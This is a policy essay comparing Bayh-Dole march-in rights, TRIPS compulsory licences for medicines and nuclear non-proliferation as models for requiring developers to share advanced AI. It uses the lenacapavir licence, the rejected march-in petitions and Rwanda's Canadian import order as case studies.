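# March-in Rights, Compulsory Licensing and Nuclear Sharing as Models for Sharing Advanced AI

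## What can be shared, and what a sharing mandate contains

A sharing mandate is a rule that requires the holder of a technology to give others access to it, or to part of what it yields, on set terms. Governments have written such rules for publicly funded inventions, patented medicines and nuclear technology. A few companies now hold the most capable AI systems, which raises the question of whether a government could make them share, and whether it could do so without also spreading the systems' dangerous abilities.

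March-in rights come from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a United States law that lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal research money. But the government keeps the power to "march in" and require the owners to license those inventions to others. Most petitions to use this power have been about drug prices.

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, provided the owner is paid. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed on common conditions for issuing these licences. Governments issue them mainly for medicines.

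Nuclear technology is the standard example of a dual-use technology, one that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. The nuclear bargain rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to admit inspectors, and in return they can get other countries' help with peaceful uses such as electricity and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes nuclear energy and checks that nobody is turning it into weapons (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

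### Patents, trade secrets and licences

A company that invents something valuable can protect it by publishing it or by hiding it.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date and only in the countries that granted it. In exchange, the owner has to describe the invention well enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. Many patent offices publish the application about 18 months after filing, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Anyone can then read the patent, but other people don't have the right to use the invention it describes.

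Hiding information means keeping it as a trade secret. Information qualifies if it is valuable because it is secret, only a limited group knows it, and the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets gives the Coca-Cola formula as an example. A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but the protection is narrow, covering theft and breach of confidence. A rival may use the same information after discovering it independently or by buying the product and taking it apart, and protection ends once the secret is public.

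Many products rely on both patents and secrecy. A company may patent a drug but keep the best way to manufacture it secret. This practical knowledge is called know-how, and much of it does not appear in any patent.

A licence is permission to use a protected invention or secret on agreed terms. A royalty is the payment for that permission, often a share of sales. The owner still owns the invention or secret after granting a licence.

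### Five things a holder can hand over

"Sharing" a technology can mean handing over permission, know-how, the object itself, a service that uses the object, or money. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year that prevents HIV infection almost completely, illustrates all five. The American company Gilead Sciences developed it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for prevention in June 2025. Gilead has shared it by choice, not under a mandate, but the contract is public, so it is unusually easy to see what was shared.

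**Permission** to make a product extends only as far as the licence's wording. In October 2024 Gilead announced licences for six manufacturers in Egypt, India and Pakistan to make the drug lenacapavir. Under Gilead's *Lenacapavir License Agreement* (2024), they pay no royalty and may sell in 120 countries. *Gilead's Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025), a critical briefing from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, lists 26 middle-income countries and territories outside the deal. The 26 include Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, although people there took part in the drug's trials. They also include Malaysia and Colombia, which have issued compulsory licences for other medicines. No lenacapavir patent is in force in ten of the 26, but the contract may still stop the six manufacturers from selling there.

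**Know-how.** The same contract gave each manufacturer 90 days after signing to request a package of technical information, which had to be sufficient for production at commercial scale. A manufacturer that missed the deadline lost its claim to the package. The Indian firm Dr. Reddy's had permission, know-how, and financial, technical and regulatory support from outside bodies, including the global health agency Unitaid. The FDA's tentative approval of the first generic still came about two years after the licence. (Tentative approval means that a drug meets American standards but patents or other exclusive rights still keep it off the American market.) This was fast for the field, and one of the supporters quoted in Cullinan (2026), *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*, compared the 16 months between Gilead's approval and the generic's with the more familiar wait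 of a decade.

**The object.** While the generic manufacturers prepared, Gilead supplied its own doses. Its *Accelerating Global Access to Lenacapavir* describes a commitment to supply up to three million people over three years at no profit, through the US government's PEPFAR programme and the Global Fund, which finances HIV programmes in poorer countries. The first doses reached sub-Saharan Africa in November 2025. Countries need no factory to use doses, which is a great advantage, but doses run out. Demand has far outstripped Gilead's supply, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026). The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) reports that generic doses arrived in Zambia a year after Gilead's doses first reached the region.

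**A service.** A patient who gets the injection from a nurse is protected for half a year without taking a vial home. Gilead's contract similarly bars hospitals and clinics from reselling the drug and requires them to return what they do not use. The service needs its own inputs. When the FDA approved the generic, Saiqa Mullick, a professor at the South African research institute Wits RHI, warned that cheap doses achieve little without health systems ready to deliver them. A shortage of tablets may be a more basic gap. People starting the injections also take lenacapavir tablets, and *Lenacapavir* (2026), from Make Medicines Affordable, a campaign for cheaper drugs, warns that a lack of tablets could undermine the whole rollout.

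A mandate to share **money** requires the holder to hand over part of what the technology earns, but nothing technical. MSF gives the American price of lenacapavir for HIV prevention as $28,218 per person per year, while the generic should cost about $40. The price of one American patient's yearly supply would therefore buy generics for about 700 people. But if nobody had the permission and know-how to make the generic, the same money would cover only one person at the American price.

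### The same five things for an AI model

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large collection of numbers. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, distinguishes two phases, training and use, which engineers call inference. During training, a program running on specialised chips processes an enormous amount of data to produce the weights. During inference, similar chips combine the weights with a user's input to produce an output. Both phases require computing power, or "compute". The chips for the most advanced models are scarce and expensive, so a handful of companies own most of them and nearly everyone else rents time on them.

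Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. A healthcare company might fine-tune a general model on its own medical data to get a diagnostic tool. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, which matters a good deal for safety.

Permission to use patents is worth much less for advanced AI than for a medicine. WIPO explains that mathematical methods and computer programs are generally not patentable in many countries. Software companies commonly keep their source code as a trade secret. Some AI techniques are patented, but no patent contains a model's weights, so a licence to all of a developer's patents would probably help the recipient very little.

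Training know-how would be worth more. It includes the code, how data is chosen and prepared, and what staff have learned from failed runs. The recipient would also need chips and the electricity to run them. Nobel and colleagues report that in some regions, connecting a new data centre to the grid takes five to seven years.

Sharing the weights means sharing the model itself, since whoever holds a copy can run and alter it without asking anyone. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Unlike vials of medicine, weights are not used up when someone uses them, and a second copy costs almost nothing. Running them still requires hardware, so a model that only a few very large clusters of chips can run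 is useless to most of the people who could download it.

Hosted access provides a model as a service that runs on the provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet and receive the outputs. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can filter and record requests, limit each user's usage, and close accounts. Providers can also restrict a powerful model to users they have checked, which is called vetted access.

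A developer's revenue can also be shared. The lenacapavir arithmetic has a parallel here. A government could spend its share on hosted access or chips, if some company is willing and allowed to sell them.

### Why danger changes the problem

Gilead also worries about diversion, in which something supplied for a permitted use ends up in a forbidden one. It fears that low-priced vials will end up in high-priced markets. The contract requires a serial number on every unit and monthly sales reports, and Gilead can order sales in a country to stop if it reasonably believes that material quantities are leaking out. MSF objects that this much tracing could expose patients who need discretion. The harm from a leak is modest, because Gilead loses a sale but a person in a country outside the contract avoids HIV.

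Diversion of a dual-use technology is a different problem because the forbidden use harms people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI tools that find software flaws so that engineers can repair them, but that may also help attackers find and exploit those flaws. A sharing rule for such a tool must account for both the recipient and everyone who might get the tool from the recipient.

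A sharing mandate also has to account for how access could be withdrawn. Withdrawing a patent licence removes the right to use an invention that was already public. That is usually enough for a medicine, because a drug factory is easy to locate and a court can order it to stop. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can still use the model after losing the right to do so. Once a developer has released weights it cannot recall them, a problem that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats as central to the policy debate. Nobel and colleagues add that the developer can no longer patch the copies or enforce its safeguards on them. External filters are trivial to disable, and fine-tuning can remove protections added in training. Developers also cannot easily predict how badly a modified model might behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists estimating a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering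 among the unsolved problems.

These things differ a lot in how far a giver can undo the gift. Payments and hosted access stop when the giver stops them, and vials get used up. Permission lapses if a court will enforce the lapse. Know-how stays because engineers can't unlearn it, so Gilead's contract can only forbid other uses of what the company taught. Weights stay too and, unlike an engineer, can be copied to a thousand places overnight.

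This argument for hosted access is not conclusive. A provider that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a hospital, or a whole country, for reasons unrelated to safety. Open weights spread power more widely and let independent researchers study a model closely. And if open-weight models trail the leading models by several months, keeping today's best weights private delays the spread of a given level of ability by about that long, unless somebody also restricts open releases. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

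### The seven parts of a mandate

Any arrangement for sharing a technology, whether voluntary or forced by a government, has to settle the same few matters. Gilead's contract covers most of them.

| Part | What it settles | Lenacapavir licence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event or finding starts the duty to share | None; Gilead chose to license |
| Beneficiary | Who receives, and on whose behalf | Six manufacturers, for people in 120 countries |
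| Thing transferred | Permission, know-how, object, service or money | Permission and know-how |
| Price | What the recipient pays or gives in return | No royalty, but manufacturers must license their improvements back to Gilead |
| Conditions | What the recipient must do and must not do | Sell only in the listed countries and for the listed uses; put a serial number on every unit |
| Enforcement | How a breach comes to light, and what follows | Monthly reports, audits, damages |
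| Withdrawal | How the sharing ends, and what the recipient keeps | Gilead can halt sales to a country, suspend the licence over poor quality or end it for a serious breach |

This is a voluntary licence because it has no trigger. In a mandate, the trigger determines when an owner loses the power to refuse, so it is the most politically important part, and owners and petitioners will fight over its wording.

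Enforcement involves detecting a breach and responding to it, and different bodies may do each. IAEA inspectors can find that a state has broken its promises, but the agency cannot punish anyone, so it reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Gilead can audit a manufacturer itself and, MSF notes, claim its estimated lost revenue as damages. Some agreements provide for neither detection nor punishment. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the production and use of such weapons but has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed it.

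Withdrawal deserves more thought than it tends to get, because it often hurts people who did not break the rules. Gilead's contract gives them limited protection. When the company halts sales to a country, patients already on the drug can keep receiving it if they have no adequate alternative. When it suspends a manufacturer over quality, both sides must arrange for supply to continue.

The choice of what to transfer limits what the other parts of the mandate can do. If a mandate requires transferring weights, its withdrawal clause is nearly useless, and both the recipients and the model have to be checked before the transfer. If it requires hosted access, the provider can withdraw that access almost instantly, so the beneficiary needs protection. A hospital that has built its work around a model, for example, would want notice, stated grounds and somebody to appeal to before the provider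 could cut off its access.

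## How march-in rights work and why petitions have failed

A march-in order requires a patent owner to let someone else use the invention, but it transfers nothing beyond that permission. No US agency has issued one. Since Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act in December 1980, the power has led to about a dozen petitions, a few settlements and, in August 2025, a threat against Harvard University. The record consists mostly of agencies' reasons for denying petitions.

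### The bargain of 1980

Before the Bayh-Dole Act, the government usually kept the rights to inventions it had paid for. It accumulated about 28,000 patents but licensed very few of them to companies, according to Woodson's *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Thomas (2016), in the Congressional Research Service report *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, illustrates the problem with a university researcher who finds a promising compound using a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Turning the compound into an approved drug takes expensive clinical trials, which may fail. If they succeed and nobody holds a patent, generic manufacturers can copy the drug at once, so companies have little reason to pay for the trials.

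The Act lets universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses keep ownership of the inventions they make with federal money, with exceptions such as weapons and intelligence work. In 1983 President Reagan extended this policy to large companies through a memorandum to agencies rather than through the statute.

In return, the owner must report an invention to the funding agency within two months of hearing about it from the inventor, decide within two years whether to keep title, and apply for a patent within a year after that. If the owner misses a deadline, the agency can demand the title, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR). A company with the exclusive right to sell the invention in the United States must also make the product substantially there, unless the agency waives the rule.

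A patent on a federally funded invention must mention the federal money. Owners sometimes leave this out, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell that march-in rights apply. In 2017, Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group that has filed several march-in petitions, complained about patents on a drug for spinal muscular atrophy. The laboratory and the company behind the drug then corrected seven patents, according to KEI's *Bayh-Dole Timeline*.

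The government keeps a permanent free licence to use the invention or have a contractor use it on the government's behalf. It also keeps the march-in power, which can benefit others, such as a generic drug company.

### Four grounds and a long procedure

Section 203 of the patent title of the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* lets the agency that funded an invention require its owner, or the owner's exclusive licensee, to license it to a "responsible applicant" on terms that are reasonable under the circumstances. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. It first has to find that action is necessary on one of four grounds:

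1. The owner has not taken effective steps to achieve "practical application" of the invention, or the agency does not expect it to take them within a reasonable time.
2. The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
3. Federal regulations require some public use of the invention, and the owner and its licensees are not reasonably providing it.
4. The owner or its exclusive licensee has not complied with the rule on manufacturing in the United States.

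Elsewhere, the Act defines "practical application" as making the product, practising the process or operating the machine under conditions which show that the invention is in use and that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". The long fight over drug prices is largely about what "reasonable terms" means.

The eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the procedure. An agency that receives information that might justify marching in must first write to the owner and ask for an informal consultation. Within 120 days of that consultation, it must either start a proceeding or tell the owner that it won't. A proceeding starts with a written notice that states the facts and the fields of use in question. The owner has 30 days to object. If the objection raises a genuine dispute about the facts, an official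 holds a hearing at which the owner can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The public can't attend any part that deals with how the owner is using the invention. After the official's findings, both sides get 30 days for written argument, and the owner can ask for oral argument. The head of the agency then has 90 days to decide. If the deadline passes without a decision, the proceeding lapses, and the agency may never march in on the same facts and reasons.

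An owner who loses can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims within 60 days. Under the statute, an appeal suspends the agency's decision only in cases of non-use or public-use regulations. A licence to meet a health need, the one ground that seems to have been written for emergencies, could therefore take effect while the owner is still in court. The regulation is broader and suspends every decision that goes against the owner, so even a health-need licence would have to wait for the appeal to end. A statute normally prevails over a regulation that conflicts with it, but no court has had to rule on this conflict.

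Petitioners have a much weaker position. Anyone can send an agency information, but section 203 gives a right of appeal only to the contractor, inventor, assignee and exclusive licensee. If NIH rejects a petition, the petitioner can do little more than ask NIH's parent department to review the decision.

### What happened to the petitions

NIH had received six petitions by 2016 and refused all of them. The Department of Energy had also received at least two by then, according to KEI's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, though Thomas found no record of a petition to any agency other than NIH. NIH refused a seventh petition in 2023. A few other requests, to the White House, the Army and others, did not lead to a march-in order either.

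**CellPro (1997)** sought a licence to keep selling Ceprate, a device used in bone marrow treatment, and its petition did not concern price. The company had lost a lawsuit for infringing patents that Johns Hopkins University held on federally funded work. Birch Bayh, the former senator whose name is on the Act, helped file the petition. The health argument seemed strong because Ceprate was the only device of its kind with FDA approval. NIH refused, saying that Johns Hopkins and its licensees were making reasonable efforts to bring their own product to market and had not tried to remove Ceprate immediately. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, also worried that forcing a licence for one company's benefit would discourage investment in federally funded medicine. CellPro went bankrupt, and Ceprate went off the market.

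**Norvir (2004 and 2012).** In December 2003 the drug company Abbott raised the price of Norvir, an HIV drug developed with federal support, by 400 percent. Essential Inventions asked NIH to license generic manufacturers, which would pay Abbott a 5 percent royalty and contribute to a research fund. NIH held a public hearing, the only one it has ever held on a march-in request. Its director, Elias Zerhouni, refused the petition, saying Abbott had made the drug sufficiently available. He called march-in an "extraordinary remedy" unsuited to controlling prices, which he said were a matter for Congress. A second petition proposed that NIH march in whenever Americans paid more than people in other high-income countries. NIH refused again in 2013, saying such a price gap did not fall under any of the four grounds for march-in.

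The 2010 petition over Fabrazyme, which treats a rare inherited illness called Fabry disease, was the best test of the health ground. Genzyme, the manufacturer, could not make enough, and patients were getting rationed doses. By KEI's account, several American patients became ill and one died. NIH still refused, saying that Genzyme was working on the problem and that no competitor was likely to get FDA approval before Genzyme had fixed it. This was a good reason, but it points to a weakness in the whole regime, since permission to make a complicated drug may not help for years in a sudden shortage.

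**Xtandi (2016 to 2024)** is a prostate cancer drug that came out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, with grants from NIH and the Army. The Japanese company Astellas sells it. When KEI and a cancer patients' group petitioned in 2016, the drug's average wholesale price was $129,269 a year, far higher than in other high-income countries. Biolyse, a generic manufacturer, offered to supply federal programmes at $3 a pill, about 95 percent below what Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, was paying. NIH refused the petition because sales were rising and it saw no sign of a shortage.

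Robert Sachs and Clare Love petitioned NIH again over Xtandi in November 2021. NIH told them in January 2022 that its review would probably take about a month, but it did not decide until March 2023, when it refused again. It said that Xtandi was widely available and that, with limited patent life remaining, a march-in proceeding would take too long to be an effective way to lower the price. The petitioners appealed two days later, and the refusal was affirmed in 2024.

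### Whether a high price can be a ground

Supporters of using march-in rights against high prices rely on the definition of practical application, which requires that the public can get an invention's benefits on reasonable terms. They argue that price is the term that matters most to patients, so an owner who charges an unreasonable price has not taken effective steps toward practical application, and the agency may march in. Peter Arno and Michael Davis made this argument in a 2001 law review article that described the Act as containing a price control nobody had ever enforced. Supporters can also invoke the health ground, arguing that a patient who can't afford a drug has a need that its owner is not meeting.

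Bayh and his co-sponsor, Robert Dole, replied in *The Washington Post* in 2002 that their law "makes no reference to a reasonable price" for the government to dictate. They wrote that march-in was for cases where a company had failed to turn the invention into a product. The law professor Adam Mossoff (2024) likewise argued before a Senate committee that the Act's plain text does not authorise price controls. Hudson Institute's *Comment Submitted to NIST on Bayh-Dole Regulations* argues that section 203 lists four specific grounds, and that Congress would have named price if it had wanted to include it.

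The drafting argument is weaker than it looks. The non-use ground depends on a defined term whose definition includes "reasonable terms". If price never counts, it is hard to see what those words are for, as an owner could comply by selling a handful of doses at a million dollars each. The sponsors' letter is also only modest evidence, since they wrote it 22 years after the vote. But the price reading has a gap too, because the Act contains no test for whether a price is reasonable. Petitioners have mostly proposed using prices in other rich countries as the test, but nothing in the text suggests this. NIH rejected that test in its 2004 decision on the glaucoma drug Xalatan, which is narrower than ruling that no price could ever be too high. No court has settled the question. An owner can appeal only a decision to march in, and no agency has ever made one.

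Presidents have tried to settle by regulation whether price alone can justify march-in, in opposite directions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, writes the Bayh-Dole regulations. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, it proposed barring agencies from exercising march-in rights on the basis of price alone. The proposal drew 81,253 submissions, and price was their most common subject, according to NIST's *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2023). NIST left the exclusion out of the final regulation of March 2023.

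In December 2023, under President Biden, NIST published a draft framework, never finalised, that would have let agencies consider whether a product's price was unreasonable. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which lobbies to keep the Act as it is, asked President Trump in March 2025 to reverse it, but the administration had not rescinded it by that October, according to Zhang (2025) in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*. The draft binds no agency, though Woodson still listed uncertainty about price among investors' concerns in 2026.

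### The Harvard proceeding

On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president that the university had breached its obligations under the Act. He alleged that Harvard had reported inventions and claimed title late, neglected the preference for American manufacturing, and not taken effective steps to bring inventions into use. Lutnick opened a review of all of Harvard's federally funded research and gave the university until September 5 to list every resulting patent and prove compliance.

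As MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* points out, the letter made two separate threats. One was to have patents licensed to third parties under section 203. The other was to take title to inventions that Harvard had not reported or claimed on time, which would leave the university with no patent on them.

Critics objected to the procedure as much as to the aim. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the letter contained no legal theory and was clearly politically motivated. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a group that supports using march-in rights against high drug prices, also called it an abuse. Mendoza would have accepted a specific case about an overpriced or scarce drug, but the letter had none. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) quotes the Bayh-Dole Coalition's complaint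 that the government has to apply the law evenly.

The regulation supports the critics. An agency is supposed to consult first, then send a notice with the facts about a particular invention and the fields of use in which it may require a licence. Lutnick announced the breach before asking for the evidence. Section 203 also gives march-in power only to the agency whose funding agreement produced the invention, so Commerce can't march in on a drug that NIH funded.

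No march-in licence has followed. Higher Ed Dive reported that Harvard disputed the allegations, and Woodson wrote in summer 2026 that no agency had ever used the power. In a separate case about Harvard's research funding, a judge ordered the administration in September 2025 to restore nearly $2.7 billion in grants, and government lawyers asked an appeals court in October 2026 to overturn the order, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

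### The 2026 debate on replacing the Act

In September 2025 Lutnick also said that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents. NIST soon issued a call for research proposals whose winners might have to share revenue with the Commerce Department. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that the government already gets 20 times more in taxes from university research parks than it would get from half of universities' royalties.

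Woodson proposes a gentler version. A company built on federally funded research would pay nothing until it had recovered its initial costs, then perhaps 5 to 10 percent of net profits until the government had got back some multiple of its investment. Only blockbusters, with revenue above a threshold such as $500 million a year, would pay more, perhaps 20 percent of profits. The government's claim would end when the initial patents expired. The money would go into a fund for science or for dividends to taxpayers. The Senate passed a version of the Bayh-Dole bill with a similar provision, which made universities repay part of any windfall, but the final law left it out.

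In a reply to Woodson in Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (2026), Dean Baker agrees that the Act needs reform but opposes giving the government a share of the profits because prices would stay high. He would instead extend public funding through clinical trials and FDA approval, so that new drugs could be sold as cheap generics from the first day. He expects public insurers to pay close to 90 percent less for them and the savings to cover the cost of the research quickly.

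In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) calls it "a profoundly bad idea" to run federally funded research like a government venture fund. The Bayh-Dole Coalition also opposes a July 2026 White House science report that proposes moving grants from universities to individual scientists. The Coalition argues in *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin* that this would undermine the university offices that license inventions.

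Congress has not replaced the Bayh-Dole Act, but agencies increasingly work around it by using contracts called Other Transaction Agreements. The Act does not cover these agreements, so the statutory march-in power does not apply to them. Anyone who wants to rely on march-in rights for a new technology would have to check which kind of contract it was funded under.

### Whether the unused power works as a threat

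Supporters of march-in rights say the power can matter even if nobody uses it, because patent owners will make concessions to avoid it. Some evidence supports this, but nearly all of it comes from KEI, which has an interest in showing that the power works.

The clearest case is a dispute between two competitors. In 1999 Ventana Medical Systems asked the Department of Energy for rights to a DNA-staining method that the University of California had licensed exclusively to Vysis. After the department had spent 30 months on fact-finding, the parties settled and Ventana got a licence. In 2001 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wanted researchers to have access to stem cell lines whose patents belonged to a foundation in Wisconsin. KEI says that HHS used the march-in power and the government's free licence as leverage and got an open licence. The free licence may have contributed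 to this result, since it already let the government use the invention. In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention threatened to march in on patents needed for bird flu vaccines, though KEI does not say how the owners responded.

Norvir is the best example involving price, though the result was partial. Faced with the petition, Abbott offered to reverse its 400 percent increase for federal programmes, which by KEI's count covered about 70 percent of patients on HIV drugs. KEI believes the offer also helped Abbott by influencing NIH's decision to refuse the petition. Abbott was also facing a public hearing and angry members of Congress, so the offer can't be attributed to the march-in power alone.

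The threat of march-in seems to have failed with Xtandi. Petitioners asked for march-in in 2016, 2019 and 2021, with public support from dozens of members of Congress, but KEI's chronology, which runs to March 2023, records no resulting price cut. By then NIH had been saying for years that it would not use the power to lower prices, and Astellas had no reason to doubt it. In the Ventana and stem cell cases, by contrast, the agency was already investigating or wanted the patents opened for its own purposes. The threat seems to work better when the agency that would carry it out wants the result than when the pressure comes only from outside. This pattern is based on a handful of cases, and there may be others that nobody can count, because the law keeps owners' reports on how they use their inventions confidential.

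An agency that can threaten march-in at will can also do so for purposes unrelated to the invention. Lutnick's letter put pressure on Harvard but named no product that the public lacked. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition's board, warned that carrying out the threat would allow uses for which the statute was never intended, and that companies would see more risk in licensing university technology. The Harvard episode is too recent to show much about whether companies actually invest less for this reason.

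### The seven parts

Section 203 sets out in detail when an agency can march in, but has almost no detail on what happens after a licence is granted. Nobody has had to work that out, because no agency has granted a march-in licence.

| Part | March-in rights |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The funding agency finds non-use, an unmet health or safety need, an unmet public-use requirement, or a breach of the rule on US manufacturing |
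| Beneficiary | A "responsible applicant", in practice usually a competing manufacturer; the public benefits through it |
| Thing transferred | Permission to use the patented invention, without know-how or products |
| Price | Terms "reasonable under the circumstances", presumably including a royalty |
| Conditions | Those in the licence, which the agency can limit to one field of use |
| Enforcement | The agency can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses; the owner can appeal, and under the regulation the licence waits until the appeal ends |
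| Withdrawal | No rule in section 203; the need for permission ends when the patent expires |

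## How compulsory licences for medicines work

Governments have used compulsory licences, unlike march-in rights. Thailand, Brazil, India and Colombia have issued them for medicines since 2006, and the price fell by at least half in each of the cases below. The common rules come from the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995 and binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

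Before TRIPS, many countries, including India, did not grant patents on medicines. Indian factories lawfully copied drugs that were patented in Europe and the United States. TRIPS requires members to offer patents in every field of technology, although the least-developed countries have until 2033 to do this for medicines. Article 31 sets the conditions for compulsory licences.

### The conditions in Article 31

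Article 31 of the WTO agreement does not list acceptable reasons for a licence, so members can write their own grounds into national law, and a high price can be one of them. An American agency, by contrast, can march in on only four grounds. Members can license semiconductor patents, however, only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct, and this limit would cover patents on AI chips.

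A government has to judge each licence on its own merits, so it can't license all cancer drugs with one decree. Anyone seeking a licence must first have asked the patent owner for one on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get it within a reasonable time. TRIPS doesn't define a reasonable time, but Indian law ordinarily caps it at six months, according to the Bombay High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014).

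The government can waive this negotiation in a national emergency, in other circumstances of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use, but it still has to inform the owner. An emergency only removes the need to negotiate first. It is not a condition for licensing a drug, though people often assume it is.

Under public non-commercial use, usually called government use, a state makes or buys a patented product for its own services, such as public hospitals, directly or through a contractor. Thailand and Colombia have both done this. Government use suits a health ministry that already pays for most of the treatment.

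Article 31 also limits the licence to the scope and duration its purpose requires. The licence can't be exclusive, so the owner can still sell the drug and license other companies. The licensee can't sell the licence separately from its business and must supply mainly the domestic market. If a court or agency has found that the owner behaved anti-competitively, the government can waive the domestic-market condition and the requirement to negotiate first, and it can take the misconduct into account when it sets the payment.

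The owner must get "adequate remuneration" that takes into account the economic value of the licence. TRIPS has no formula for this, and countries have set very different amounts. The owner can have a court or another independent higher authority review both the licence and the payment, but Article 31 does not suspend the licence during the review. In India, the licensee could sell its generic during more than two years of appeals because the appeal tribunal refused to suspend the licence. Under the Bayh-Dole regulation, by contrast, a march-in licence must wait until the owner's appeal ends.

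The government must be able to end the licence once the circumstances that led to it no longer exist and are unlikely to return. It must also protect the legitimate interests of the licensee, who may have built a production line by then.

### The Doha Declaration and the security exception

In 1998 about 40 drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to bring in cheaper medicines. They dropped the case in April 2001, after protests around the world. Two months later the United States withdrew a WTO complaint about Brazil's rules on compulsory licences. Poorer countries wanted firmer protection than these withdrawals gave them, and in November 2001 WTO ministers meeting in Doha adopted the Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health.

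The Doha Declaration confirmed that each member can choose its grounds for issuing compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. It named HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as diseases that can cause one. It did not amend Article 31, which already allowed most of this, but it made it much harder for another government to argue that a licence on an HIV drug broke the rules.

Article 73 is a separate security exception. A member can take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns fissionable materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. A member can also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests. So a government could rely on Article 73 both to override a patent and to refuse to share information.

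The words "it considers" do not give governments complete freedom. In a 2020 ruling on a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia over pirated sports broadcasts, a WTO panel accepted that the break in relations between the two countries was an emergency and excused some Saudi measures. It did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster, because it saw no plausible link between that failure and Saudi security.

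### Rwanda's order from Canada

The rule on domestic supply is a problem for countries that have no drug industry. Rwanda could license a drug, but nobody there could make it, and a manufacturer elsewhere would be producing mainly for export, which the rule restricts. The Doha ministers asked for a solution, and in 2003 WTO members agreed on a waiver. They later made it a permanent amendment, Article 31bis, which has been in force since 2017. One programme, which shipped medicine from Canada to Rwanda, has used the waiver.

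In May 2004, Canada passed a law to apply the waiver. MSF asked the Canadian company Apotex to make a pill combining three HIV drugs (zidovudine, lamivudine and nevirapine). Apotex had to develop the pill, the Canadian government had to add it to the law's list of eligible products, and the drug regulator had to approve it. These steps took until 2006.

The importing country then has to notify the WTO of the product and the quantity it needs. It must also confirm that it can't make enough of the product itself, though the rules presume this for least-developed countries such as Rwanda. If the drug is patented in the importing country, that country must also issue its own compulsory licence or say that it intends to. No WTO body has to approve the notification. Rwanda sent its notification in July 2007, for 260,000 packs.

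Apotex asked the patent owners for voluntary licences, didn't get them on acceptable terms, and applied to Canada's Commissioner of Patents in early September. The commissioner granted the licence about two weeks later. Such a licence can cover only the quantity the importer needs, and the manufacturer must export all of it. The packs need special labels, and where practical the pills need a distinctive colour or shape, so that customs officers can spot any that turn up elsewhere. Before shipping, the manufacturer must also publish the quantities and distinguishing features on a website. The royalty is based on the drug's value to the importing country but is due only in the exporting country, so the owner doesn't collect twice.

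Rwanda still had to hold a public tender, which Apotex won in May 2008 at 19.5 US cents a pill. Apotex sent about 15.6 million pills in two shipments, the first that September and the second a year later. At two pills a day, this would treat about 21,000 people for a year at $142 per person. The first pills left Canada 14 months after Rwanda's notification and more than four years after Canada passed its law, although the decision on the licence took only two weeks.

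Apotex said it would not repeat the process unless Canada simplified it. A manufacturer has to pay for development before it has a buyer, and can then sell only a fixed quantity to the countries that asked. A poor country has to announce that it intends to get round a patent. The largest markets, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, are among the nine members that promised never to import under the system. Bolivia tried to use the system in 2021, when it asked for COVID vaccines from Biolyse, the Canadian company that had offered to make Xtandi. Canada never added the vaccine to its list of medicines that could be exported this way.

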